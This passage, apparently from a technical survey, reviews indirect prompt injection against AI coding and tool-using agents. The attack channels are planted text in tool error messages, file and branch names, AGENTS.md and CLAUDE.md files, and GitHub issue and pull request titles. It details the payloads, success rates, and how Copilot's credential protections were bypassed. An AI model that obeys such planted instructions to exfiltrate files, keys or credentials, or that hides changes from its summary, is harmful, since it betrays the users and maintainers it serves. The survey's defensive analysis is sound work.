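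In a live test, 54 simulated alerts led to 41 proposed actions. Of these, 36 were correct proposals to block the attacking address, including one made after an alert with planted text. In one, the model proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected the action. The other four would have blocked an address when the right response was to disable a user account.

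The system held all 41 actions for a person's approval and carried out none, so the test provides little evidence of how the checks would perform alone. A format check can confirm that a target is a valid internet address, but not whether it belongs to an attacker or to the company's payment provider, and a planted log entry could contain either address.

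## Error messages returned by tools

An agent reads logs only when its task requires them, but every agent that uses tools receives error messages, because some of its calls fail. After a failed call, the agent has to repeat the call, change it, try another tool, or stop and tell the user. The error message is often its only guide to which to choose, so an attacker who can write the message can influence that choice.

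### Why the model receives errors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A protocol error means something was wrong with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the tool could not do the job, for example because a travel date was in the past or an outside service was down. Under the July 2026 specification, clients should pass tool execution errors, which it calls "actionable feedback", to the model, and may also pass on protocol errors.

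The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have also let the model read errors about invalid arguments by reclassifying them from protocol errors to tool execution errors. Their guide for Python developers explains that the model chose the call, so it should see the result and get a chance to recover.

Most of the useful information in a tool's error message is in free text. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers and checked what ordinary software could learn from the results' typed fields, which have a fixed format. Those fields marked 18 as failures and indicated a broad response in 8, but never gave a specific cause or repair. The free text often said more about the cause. A developer who wants an agent to recover from errors therefore has little choice but to let the model read that text.

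A tool's operator doesn't necessarily write the error messages it returns. In May 2025, Kosman's *Poison everywhere* demonstrated a weather tool with harmless code that returned whatever an outside weather service sent it. The service replied with an error saying that the next request had to include the contents of a private key file. The agent read the file with a different tool and tried again with the key attached. It then got the forecast, so the task appeared to have gone well. Kosman reports no success rate, but the example shows why checking a tool's code and description before installing it is not enough.

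### The VATS experiment

*VATS* (Patel and Pai, June 2026) tries to measure whether a planted instruction works better in an error than in an ordinary result. In the threat model, the attacker controls one tool, a code search, and can make it return any error, but can't change the system prompt or the user's messages. The agent can also send e-mail, read files and make web requests. Its system prompt tells it to use its best judgment when a tool fails, and doesn't warn it about planted instructions.

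The first error message, which the researchers call the seed, claimed that a login had expired and told the agent to e-mail a list of the user's files to an address before retrying. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the e-mail. In the minority of responses that contained no tool call, the researchers used another model to judge whether the agent had agreed to send it.

The researchers then varied the seed with seven mutation operators. Six of them each change one feature:

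- the type of error, such as an expired login or a rate limit
- the framing, such as an order, a correction or a claim that the action has already happened
- the amount of official-looking detail
- the position of the instruction in the message
- the use of names from the MCP world in place of generic ones
- the urgency

The seventh has a language model reword the message without changing any of these. The three most successful variants went on to the next round. For comparison, the researchers planted instructions in three successful search results.

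| Model | Instruction in successful results | Seed error | Error variants that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 9 of 39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 26 of 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67% | 0% | 26 of 40 |

The average attack success rate rose from 16.7% for successful tool results to 50% for the seed error. After one round of changes, every model had obeyed at least one variant. Patel and Pai attribute this to "implicit authority", meaning that a model treats an error as something it must act on and so is less suspicious of it than of other text.

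### What the 50% consists of

The 50% figure means that two of the four models obeyed the instruction in the error message, and each model was tested on only one message. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 obeyed, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3 did not. Qwen3's result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, since it obeyed most of the instructions in successful results but ignored the one in the error.

The samples are also very small. Each model's average success rate equals the share of variants that scored 100%, so every variant must have scored either 0% or 100%, which is what one run per variant would produce. The comparison group had only three payloads. If those had worked as often as the error variants did, all three would still have failed about 38% of the time on Gemini and 46% of the time on GPT-5.5. Only for GLM-5.1, at about 4%, is chance an unlikely explanation. (This is generous to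 the hypothesis, because the later error variants descend from ones that had already succeeded.)

Another problem is that the paper describes the instructions in the two conditions as identical, but they differ in the example in its appendix. In the successful result, a note asks the agent to send its search results to an address "for indexing". The agent already has the results, so it gains nothing by sending them. In the error, sending the e-mail appears to be the only way to get the search working again. Agents may have obeyed because they were stuck, and a successful result that withheld half the answer might have worked just as well.

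*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) offers some support for this reading. It compares two pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure. The failed attacks told the agent to drop its task or ignore earlier instructions. The successful ones kept the task and made the attacker's action look like a minor step within it. Two pairs are limited evidence, but an error message with an instruction to do something "before retrying" has the same form as the successful attacks.

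### Where the instruction sits

The only change to the seed that worked on all four models was placing the instruction between an explanation of the error and a closing sentence. Patel and Pai call this the "middle" position, and they conclude that the instruction's position is the main reason models comply.

The seed had no closing sentence, so the researchers had to add one. They wrote that the system would try to recover automatically once the agent had completed the step. This promise gives the agent a new reason to comply, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of position. A neutral closing sentence would have made a fairer test. Putting the instruction first worked on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 but not on the other two models.

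The other changes had no consistent effect either. A false compliance block worked on every model except GLM-5.1, and a false rate limit worked on every model except GPT-5.5. Moderate urgency worked only on GLM-5.1. Some of these differences are probably noise, since there was one message per change and apparently one run per message.

GPT-5.5 obeyed the fewest variants, but in four of the nine cases where it obeyed, it also flagged the instruction as suspicious. Noticing an attack did not reliably protect Claude Sonnet 4.6 in LogJack either. Errors can do damage even when the agent doesn't obey them. Qwen3 abandoned the user's original task in 88% of trials, including many in which it sent no e-mail.

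### No success against Gemini CLI and Codex

Patel and Pai then tried the same payloads on two finished coding agents, Gemini CLI 0.41.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI Codex 0.129.0 with GPT-5.5. Neither sent the e-mail, and both called the instruction an attempt to steal data.

The researchers give two explanations. The first is that both agents had a file of instructions for the code repository and a harness that asks the user to approve sensitive commands. The second is that both could search the code themselves, so when the attacker's search tool failed, they used their own and finished the task. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more. If it was the agents' own search, they might do worse with a tool they can't replace, such as a connection to a company's customer database. Tenet also reported hijacking Codex, among other agents, with a forged Sentry event, so the zero applies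 to these payloads and not to everything a tool can return.

### Honest advice that agents can't follow

Most error messages have no attacker behind them, and researchers can use them to study how much agents rely on error text in general. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 3,001 error messages in the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 tell the caller what to do next. About half of those instructions are right only under conditions the server can't check, such as the caller having a terminal. For login and credential errors, 62 of 67 instructions involve a terminal command, a settings change or a web page. OpenAI's Codex agents labelled the messages, so the exact counts may be slightly off.

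Xu and Wu then tested what happens when an agent can't do what the error message suggests. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, replayed each one up to a certain call, and made that call fail. From the same saved point, they tried different error messages and checked whether the agent still completed its turn correctly. They ran 15,120 trials on five OpenAI models between 24 and 27 September 2026. The agents could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock.

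In 24 of the scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent could recover by calling a login tool it already had, using credentials from earlier in the conversation. Agents recovered 82% of the time when the error message gave only the cause, but 45% of the time when it also included a terminal command.

| Model | Cause only | Cause and terminal command | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
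| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, usually stopped without calling another tool. In 48 of its 68 failed trials, its last message left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu call this "literal compliance", meaning that the agent treats the suggested step as the only possible repair and stops when it can't carry it out.

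The text of the error message had little effect when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument. Recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate for a bare "Operation failed." The text mattered when the agent had no other evidence of the problem, as with a rate limit. Agents that saw only "Operation failed" recovered from a rate limit 59% of the time, apparently mostly by retrying. When the message mentioned the limit, recovery fell to 5%, and adding advice to wait left it at 6%. The test did not enforce a waiting period, so it counted agents that sensibly stopped as failures. Recovery rose to 88% when the message advised waiting and then repeating a named call.

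These results show that a single sentence in an error message can decide what an agent does next, even when its own tools offer a better option. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because the advice was honest and the agents had no terminal in which to run a harmful command. When the message named the wrong tool for an expired login, the agents recovered 81% of the time, almost as often as with no advice.

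GPT-6 Astra's 69-point loss also doesn't show that it is easier to hijack than GPT-5.5. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI describes Astra as quicker to stop and hand work back to the user. Stopping is annoying when an error is genuine but would be a good response to a malicious one. A model that takes written instructions more literally could still be more vulnerable to planted ones. Testing this would require an experiment with harmful advice and working tools.

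### Deleting the advice and keeping the cause

Xu and Wu tested a simple remedy for developers who can't change the servers they connect to. They prompted a small model, GPT-6 Luna, to edit each error before it reaches the agent, removing every sentence that tells the caller what to do and keeping every sentence about what went wrong.

For expired logins, deleting the command from the error message raised recovery from 45% to 82%, the same rate as when the message had never contained it. Deleting correct advice about expired logins made no measurable difference. The researchers also ran the prompt that deletes advice on 764 real messages in which the advice could be separated from the cause of the error. It removed the advice from 752 but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548. Processing all 949 messages that contained advice cost nine cents.

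Deleting the advice from an error message doesn't help when the agent needs it. When a permission was missing, agents never recovered if the message gave only the cause, but they recovered 53% of the time if it named the login tool. Rate limits show the same pattern. Xu and Wu therefore suggest that server developers rewrite their advice as a call to one of the server's own tools. This change raised recovery from expired logins to 84%.

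Deletion is a promising but untested defence against attacks. It would have removed the instruction from Patel and Pai's seed message, and they similarly propose keeping technical error codes separate from help text. But one of their variants contained no instruction. It claimed that the system had already sent the file list to the attacker's address, and GLM-5.1 and Qwen3 then sent the list themselves. A filter that looks for advice might well leave that claim in. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs pose a similar problem, since an attacker can rely mainly on the supposed cause to persuade the agent. The filter is also a language model reading untrusted text, so an attacker could aim instructions at it.

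Rewriting error messages also has a drawback. Honest advice and planted instructions both work best when they name a tool the agent can call immediately, so if servers adopt this style, malicious errors will look more like normal ones.

### Is implicit authority real?

Patel and Pai say that a separate "corrective reasoning mode" remains speculative. The broader claim, that models give error text special weight, has some independent support. In October 2025, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, tested ten models with attacks that included false errors and instructions in retrieved data. False errors succeeded 39.21% of the time on average, compared with 20% for instructions in retrieved data, and succeeded more often on nine of the ten models.

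GPT-5 was the exception, with 1.31% for false errors and 30% for retrieved data. The retrieved-data figures are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 trials per model, and the wording again differed between conditions. False errors worked well as a disguise on most of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, but pretending to be the user worked better than false errors or retrieved data, at 45.69%.

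Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) provide evidence against the hypothesis in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. After a failed call, they gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same honest guidance either at the end of the error message or in a new user message that also described the failure. The user message led to the right next action more often for 10 of the 13 models. Without guidance, five of the six models in the first main experiment repeated a call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, which doesn't look like automatic error correction. Guidance inside the error still helped most models. However, the study doesn't compare error text with the text of a successful result, and testing the hypothesis requires that comparison.

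Patel and Pai also examined the written reasoning of GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.1 described the planted instruction as a step in a procedure in 53% of traces with a structured error and in none of the traces without one. But they chose payloads that had already worked as errors on at least one model. The traces they quote from the condition without a structured error still refer to an error message or a rate limit, so the experiment may have changed only the formatting. Formatting can matter by itself. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded substantially more often in free-form tool output than in structured formats, the reverse of what the traces would suggest.

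Implicit authority is therefore still a hypothesis. At least three other explanations could account for the same results: the agent is stuck and trying to finish its task, the attacker's action looks like part of that task, or the sentence reads like something a user would write, which Ye and colleagues found can matter more than the role marker around it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the sentence and the blocked task the same, change only whether the result counts as an error, and repeat each trial many times.

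### Failures with no planted instruction

An attacker may be able to hijack an agent without writing any instructions. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) discusses an August 2026 demonstration in which a website changed which tool an agent used by returning only a refusal status. Willison (2026) at first classified the attack as prompt injection. After a reader objected that the model had not followed an instruction from the website, he called it "more of a confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead it to take the harmful action.

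When an outsider chooses the status code a tool returns and the agent acts on it, the status code is an input channel. This isn't a hijack by the definition used here, because there is no planted instruction to carry out. Guardrails that scan for suspicious text can't detect it, because a status code contains none. Such guardrails already missed nearly all the planted commands in cloud logs.

Failures can also weaken an agent's precautions. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents dropped a required protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs when the faults targeted protective services, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. Agents also acted without the protection in 84 of 251 runs that had no fault.

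The August attack may be less reliable than its reported success rate of 60–80% suggests. A product manager known as fatherlinux, who builds a filtering tool called Trentina, tried to recreate it with a harmless payload against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions. The payload never ran in eight trials, although the agent downloaded it in six. fatherlinux admits to not being an expert in such attacks.

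Trentina now replaces some bare errors with a warning that the site may be hostile and that the agent should not try to reach it with another tool. Given this warning, the agent stopped and downloaded nothing, though fatherlinux doesn't say how many trials this covers. This defence depends on the agent obeying advice in a tool result, and a filter that deletes all such advice would delete the warning too.

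## File names, branch names and files loaded by name

A file name can reach the model just because the file exists, so an attacker who can add a file to a project may not need the agent to open it. An error message, by contrast, reaches the model because a tool call failed.

### How a name arrives without its file

A coding agent has to know what a project contains before it can choose which files to read, so its tools return many names. A directory listing is mostly names. A text search usually prints the file's name beside each matching line, and an agent reviewing a proposed change sees the names of the files the contributor added. An attachment normally keeps the name its sender gave it. Some harnesses also add a summary of the open project to every prompt.

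*Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that three of the agents it examined always put directory listings in the prompt. The others included them when the model called a listing tool. In the paper's example, an otherwise harmless project contains a malicious folder, which might have come with a third-party library. The project's owner may never have looked at the names in that folder.

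### Tenable's two advisories

In 2025 Tenable, the company that planted instructions in Google's cloud logs, showed that a file name could hijack two coding assistants. The first was GitHub Copilot Chat, which runs in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes the attack on version 0.28.0 in agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4, on VS Code 1.101.2 and macOS 15.5.

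The planted file name was a sentence of about 150 characters, well within the limit on most file systems. It was an instruction for any AI assistant that saw it to open the file and follow the instructions inside, which were to run a setup script. The script sent a file from the computer to an outside website. Copilot's harness added the project's file names to the user's prompt, so the user could set off the attack by typing "hello". The name only had to get the file opened, and the contents could be any length.

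The attack did not work every time, and Tenable gives no success rate. Some steps also needed the user's approval, which Tenable thinks a hurried user may give. A version without the script needed fewer planted files but more approvals.

Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test of the second assistant, the code editor Windsurf, using version 1.10.7 in Write mode with the SWE-1 model. The file name was almost the same, but the file told the agent to open a web address and fill in details such as the user's name, the folder's contents and the text of the current file. Windsurf's page-reading tool required no approval, so the agent sent the data without asking the user.

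Tenable rated both flaws medium severity. The Windsurf flaw scored 4.6 out of 10. The attack requires a file on the victim's machine and some action by the victim, and it does limited damage.

### What the trust prompt asks

Both companies pointed to Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that Windsurf also uses. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether they trust whoever wrote its files. Microsoft told Tenable in October 2025 that Copilot's behaviour fitted the feature's intended design and was not a security vulnerability. Windsurf believed the feature "somewhat mitigated" the problem.

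Microsoft has a point, because a hostile project can do harm in a trusted folder without Copilot or any other AI. Google Cloud describes a real malicious settings file, linked to a known attacker. The editor reads the file when someone opens the project folder, which leads to outside code being downloaded and run.

But the question was meant to control whether tools and extensions could execute code from the folder, which is a different risk. VS Code (2021) explained when the feature was new that the question is about the authors because only the user knows where the code came from. A user who clicks "yes" probably believes they are vouching for a colleague or a well-known project. With an agent installed, they are also letting every file name in the folder reach a model that can run commands. Those names may come from libraries the authors never inspected, or from files added after the user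 answered.

Tenable points out that Windsurf's AI chat stops working if the user clicks "no", so anyone who opened the folder to use the assistant has to click "yes".

VS Code's current documentation is more open about this. *Workspace Trust* warns that an agent could pull any file into its context, which could "theoretically" cause a prompt injection. It advises users to keep a project in restricted mode, where agents are disabled, until they have reviewed it. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* adds that one decision can cover both a folder and the MCP servers configured in it. To catch Tenable's attack, a reviewer would have to read the file names as sentences, which is easy in a small project but unlikely in one with ten thousand files.

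Claude Code's warning about trusting a folder also has a gap, because planted configuration files set it off but an ordinary README does not. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported on an attack in which a project's README, the text file that introduces most projects, recommended running a security checker. When a user asked for security testing, the agent ran the checker, which was the attacker's program.

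There is no public record of a fix for either of Tenable's findings. According to Tenable's Copilot advisory, Microsoft will not release one, although it passed the report to its engineers after Tenable reproduced the attack on 20 October 2025. Tenable suggested that Windsurf require approval for the page-reading tool, but no fix existed when Tenable published on 14 October, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-41975 · Windsurf · Windsurf* (2025) listed none two days later. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025), the catalogue entry for the flaw, was updated in October 2026 but still mentions no fixed version. Such entries often lag behind the software, so current versions may already be fixed.

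### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Tenable wrote its file names for a model to read, whereas an attacker in early 2026 wrote file and branch names for a command shell to execute. The attacker also tried to hijack Claude in the same campaign.

The attacker, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, searched public repositories for exploitable GitHub Actions workflows between 21 February and 2 March 2026 (Sharma, 2026). These workflows are automated jobs that run when something happens in a repository. For example, a workflow might check the formatting of every pull request. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but it is unclear how much a person guided it.

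| Project | Where the attacker put the text | What interpreted it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name | Shell | Command probably ran |
| RustPython | Branch name | Shell | Shell tried the command, but decoding failed |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | File name | Shell | Command ran |
| awesome-go | Program code | Workflow | Code ran and sent out an access token |
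| Akri | Script | Workflow | Code ran |
| Trivy | Build step | Workflow | Attacker stole a credential and took over the repository |
| ambient-code's platform | CLAUDE.md | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model refused |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | Issue text | Claude | Model ignored the instructions |

Trivy, a widely used security scanner, had the worst damage. The attacker made its repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious editor extension. Sharma's count of successful attacks varies from four to six within one post, partly because the evidence for some of them is indirect.

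In the Microsoft case, the attacker hid the attack in the branch name of a pull request that changed a single character, then posted a comment that triggered a formatting workflow. The workflow pasted the branch name into a shell command, and the shell treated part of the name as a separate command. The evidence for this is a pause of 2 minutes and 38 seconds in a step that should take milliseconds.

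Datadog, which makes monitoring software, had its own records of the attack to examine. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, explains that the attacker added a documentation file with an encoded command in its name. A workflow collected the names of the changed files and pasted the list into a script. The first attempt failed, but a second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded. Within two more minutes, the attacker had used the workflow's permissions to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Company-wide rules protected the main branch and the release tags, and the attacker could not reach any important secrets.

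Datadog also has a language model that checks every pull request for malicious changes. It flagged the first one within about half a minute, but by then the workflow had already tried to run the command. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours later.

### One field, two interpreters

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly describing the attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is anywhere outside data enters a system, such as a branch name or a file name, and a sink is anywhere the system acts on that data. A single source can feed several sinks. For example, Datadog's workflow gave a list of changed files to a shell, and a review agent would also read that list.

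Programmers can protect the shell by storing the file or branch name in an environment variable and referring only to that variable in the script. The shell parses the command before it inserts the value, so it never runs the value as code. Datadog's fix did this and also restricted who could start the workflow.

This does not protect the model, which reads the name either way. Tenable's screenshots show that its file name reached Copilot's prompt even when "escaped", meaning marked so that other software treats it as plain data. A filter for shell attacks would probably miss Tenable's file name too, because it consists of ordinary words and punctuation. A check for persuasive sentences could miss an encoded shell command.

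Hamsen and colleagues give an example workflow in which Claude sorts pull requests by title, with a defence for each interpreter, the shell and the model. The workflow passes the title safely through the shell in an environment variable and writes it to a file. Claude may read only that file and write only one other, and a script then rejects any answer that isn't one of three permitted categories. The title could still hijack the model, but a successful attacker could only get a pull request put in the wrong category.

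### What Claude did

The attacker targeted Claude through two different fields. One was CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads automatically. In ambient-code's repository, the attacker opened a pull request that replaced this file with instructions for Claude to alter the README, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The review workflow, which any GitHub user could start, downloaded the attacker's copy of the project and had Claude read CLAUDE.md as its main instructions.

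Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and opened its review with a security warning. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's review guidelines. Claude identified the file in its context as the attacker's version, refused again and advised the maintainers not to merge.

Sharma credits both Claude's refusal and the workflow's short list of permitted commands. That list would have stopped Claude from changing files or pushing code, but it allowed comments. As far as Sharma's account shows, only Claude's refusal prevented the false approval.

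The attacker opened two issues (public bug reports or requests) in a Datadog repository where Claude assigns each new issue to a team. In them, the attacker told Claude to label every open issue or to edit the file that determines who must review changes. Both times, Claude noted the injection attempt and continued with its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues don't give the model version.

These refusals are encouraging, but the attacks were crude. In the Datadog issues, the attacker openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions. That approach also failed against the log-reading agents that Pasquini and colleagues hijacked with a false diagnosis. Hamsen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, a number a bot can easily make.

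### Files that become instructions

The harness looks for CLAUDE.md by name. If the file is in the right folder, its contents reach the model before it starts work, as guidance for the whole session. The same text in a file called notes.txt would reach the model only if it opened the file, and would then arrive as a tool result. AGENTS.md is the shared equivalent of CLAUDE.md for Codex, Cursor and other agents. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September 2026 if it finds no CLAUDE.md.

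Researchers disagree about how to classify such files. *Takedown* classifies an attack through a rule file as direct prompt injection, the category for text from the user, but an attack through a directory listing as indirect. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats AGENTS.md as untrusted, like source code and tool output, because it belongs to the repository. Treating the file as untrusted is safer when an agent works on other people's code, but awkward for a team that wrote the file for agents to follow.

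The direct way to plant such a file is to commit it to a repository. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) reports that when Codex ran without a person present, it followed instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before it began the user's request.

A library can also write an AGENTS.md file while an agent is building the project. In a demonstration in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a malicious library checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, created an AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and to omit the delay from its summary of the changes. Reviewing the repository beforehand would not have revealed the file, because it did not exist yet.

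### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The company said its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package, and researchers had traced the instruction to install it back to this file. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

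A website can save an AGENTS.md file to a user's Downloads folder without a click, and it chooses the file's contents. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer visited Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file and show a notification, while Brave asks first. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it up.

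The planted file was 13 kilobytes of what looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. It told Codex to register a new MCP server in settings that apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions in any folder. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the length and dull tone helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

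In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* gives neither the number of attempts nor the model versions. The figures come from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick notes that nobody has independently checked them.

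The researchers then wrote their own CLAUDE.md asking Claude Code to send its traffic through a supposed company gateway that was really their own server. Claude Code made the change about half the time, giving the server the user's login token. Forever considers Claude much harder to fool, but the two rates don't measure that difference because the files contained different requests.

About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads. But those customers are presumably mostly companies, and a company might be counted even if only one employee did it once.

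Folder trust fails here much as it did with file names. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and according to Markovic, Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. The user accepted the folder as it was then, but any website they visit later can add files to it.

Forever argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Neither had responded publicly to the research by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

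Codex could still refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask the user again when one appears in a folder they have already trusted. Browsers on Windows and macOS normally mark downloaded files as coming from the internet, and a harness could check for that mark before treating a file as instructions. This check would not help against a file that a library writes during a build, because that file never passes through a browser.

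## Pull request titles, issue titles and commit metadata

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or pull request on a public project, and both need a title. Some projects have an agent that starts work as soon as either arrives, so the title can reach a model before any maintainer reads it. These agents often run inside the project's automated build system, on a machine that also holds some of the project's credentials.

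### From an issue to a prompt

A new issue, comment or pull request can start a GitHub Actions workflow, the kind of automated job that hackerbot-claw attacked. GitHub runs the job on a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), that machine may receive an access token for the repository, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. A job that includes an agent normally also needs a key or login for the model.

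The workflow's author writes the agent's prompt as a template, with fixed instructions and placeholders for details such as the issue's number, title and author. GitHub fills in the placeholders before the agent starts, so the model receives the title, which a stranger may have written, in the same message as the maintainers' instructions. The title has no marker to set it apart, unlike a log entry or error message, which arrives marked as a tool result.

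Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's claude-code-action, a ready-made step for running Claude, and more than 1,000 that use Google's equivalent for Gemini. All the AI actions Wiz reviewed put text from outsiders into the prompt. Anthropic's action first strips invisible characters, HTML comments and other text that GitHub doesn't display. This removes hidden instructions, but visible ones still reach the prompt.

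By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is a contributor's own copy of the repository. Wiz lists several other triggers that provide secrets, including new issues, comments and the pull request trigger `pull_request_target`. An agent can't run without its model key, so maintainers who want it to review strangers' changes have a reason to choose the riskier trigger.

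### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak credentials. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping to extend it beyond Anthropic's product. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that criminals use to direct malware. In this attack, GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data.

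| Product | Planted field | Missing restriction | What leaked | Severity | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | No limit on tools, and commands inherited all secrets | Anthropic key and GitHub token | 9.4 out of 10, critical | Blocked one command, updated documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | No built-in check on who starts it | Gemini key | No score given | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
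| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Secrets removed from the agent's commands but not from its other processes | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | No score given | Called it a known limitation, paid $500 |

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan's pull request title contained text that appeared to end the part of the prompt it was in, followed by instructions for Claude to run commands. Claude listed the running programs and their environment variables, which included the secrets, and returned the list as a security finding. The workflow posted the finding on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The finding also went into the job's log, where a maintainer would be less likely to notice it.

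The attack only works if the repository makes secrets available to pull requests from outsiders, which Guan acknowledges is not the default. He doesn't give the model version or a success rate. The pull request in his screenshot is number 37 in a test repository, so he may have needed several attempts.

Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its fix blocked the command that lists running programs, but Guan points out that an agent can get the same information by reading a system file. He recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs. He had not tried a full bypass of the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

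In the Gemini attack, the researchers opened an issue with a request planted in its title and reinforced the request in comments. Gemini then posted its own API key publicly on the issue. SecurityWeek reports that Google's fix added extra warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Similar warnings did not stop the agents Tenet tested with forged Sentry reports.

Models may also fail to recognise what they are leaking. Some workflows log in to Google Cloud before the agent starts, which leaves a file of credentials on the machine. Wiz opened an issue asking for an inventory of files for a changelog. Gemini refused to put the inventory in a new issue but printed it, including the credentials, in the workflow's log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised such a file as sensitive only after reading it, and with full logging switched on, the contents were already in the log.

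### Copilot's three extra protections

Copilot Agent starts work on an issue when a maintainer assigns the issue to it. Guan's issue contained a harmless-looking debugging request, with further instructions in an HTML comment that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer who assigned it would have seen only the request. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (August 2025) had already used a planted issue to make Copilot insert a backdoor into a program.

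GitHub had added three protections against credential theft, and Guan got past all of them. The first removed secrets from the environment of any command Copilot ran, but the agent's main process and its MCP server still had them, and a command could read them there. The second scanned each commit for text that looked like a credential, so Guan had Copilot encode the data. The third limited which internet addresses Copilot could reach, but it had to allow GitHub. Copilot committed the encoded credentials to an ordinary pull request, and Guan downloaded them.

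GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after he used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then called the problem a known design limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published a security advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on vulnerable versions. Without an advisory, maintainers whose workflows specify a fixed version of an action may never learn that they have a reason to update.

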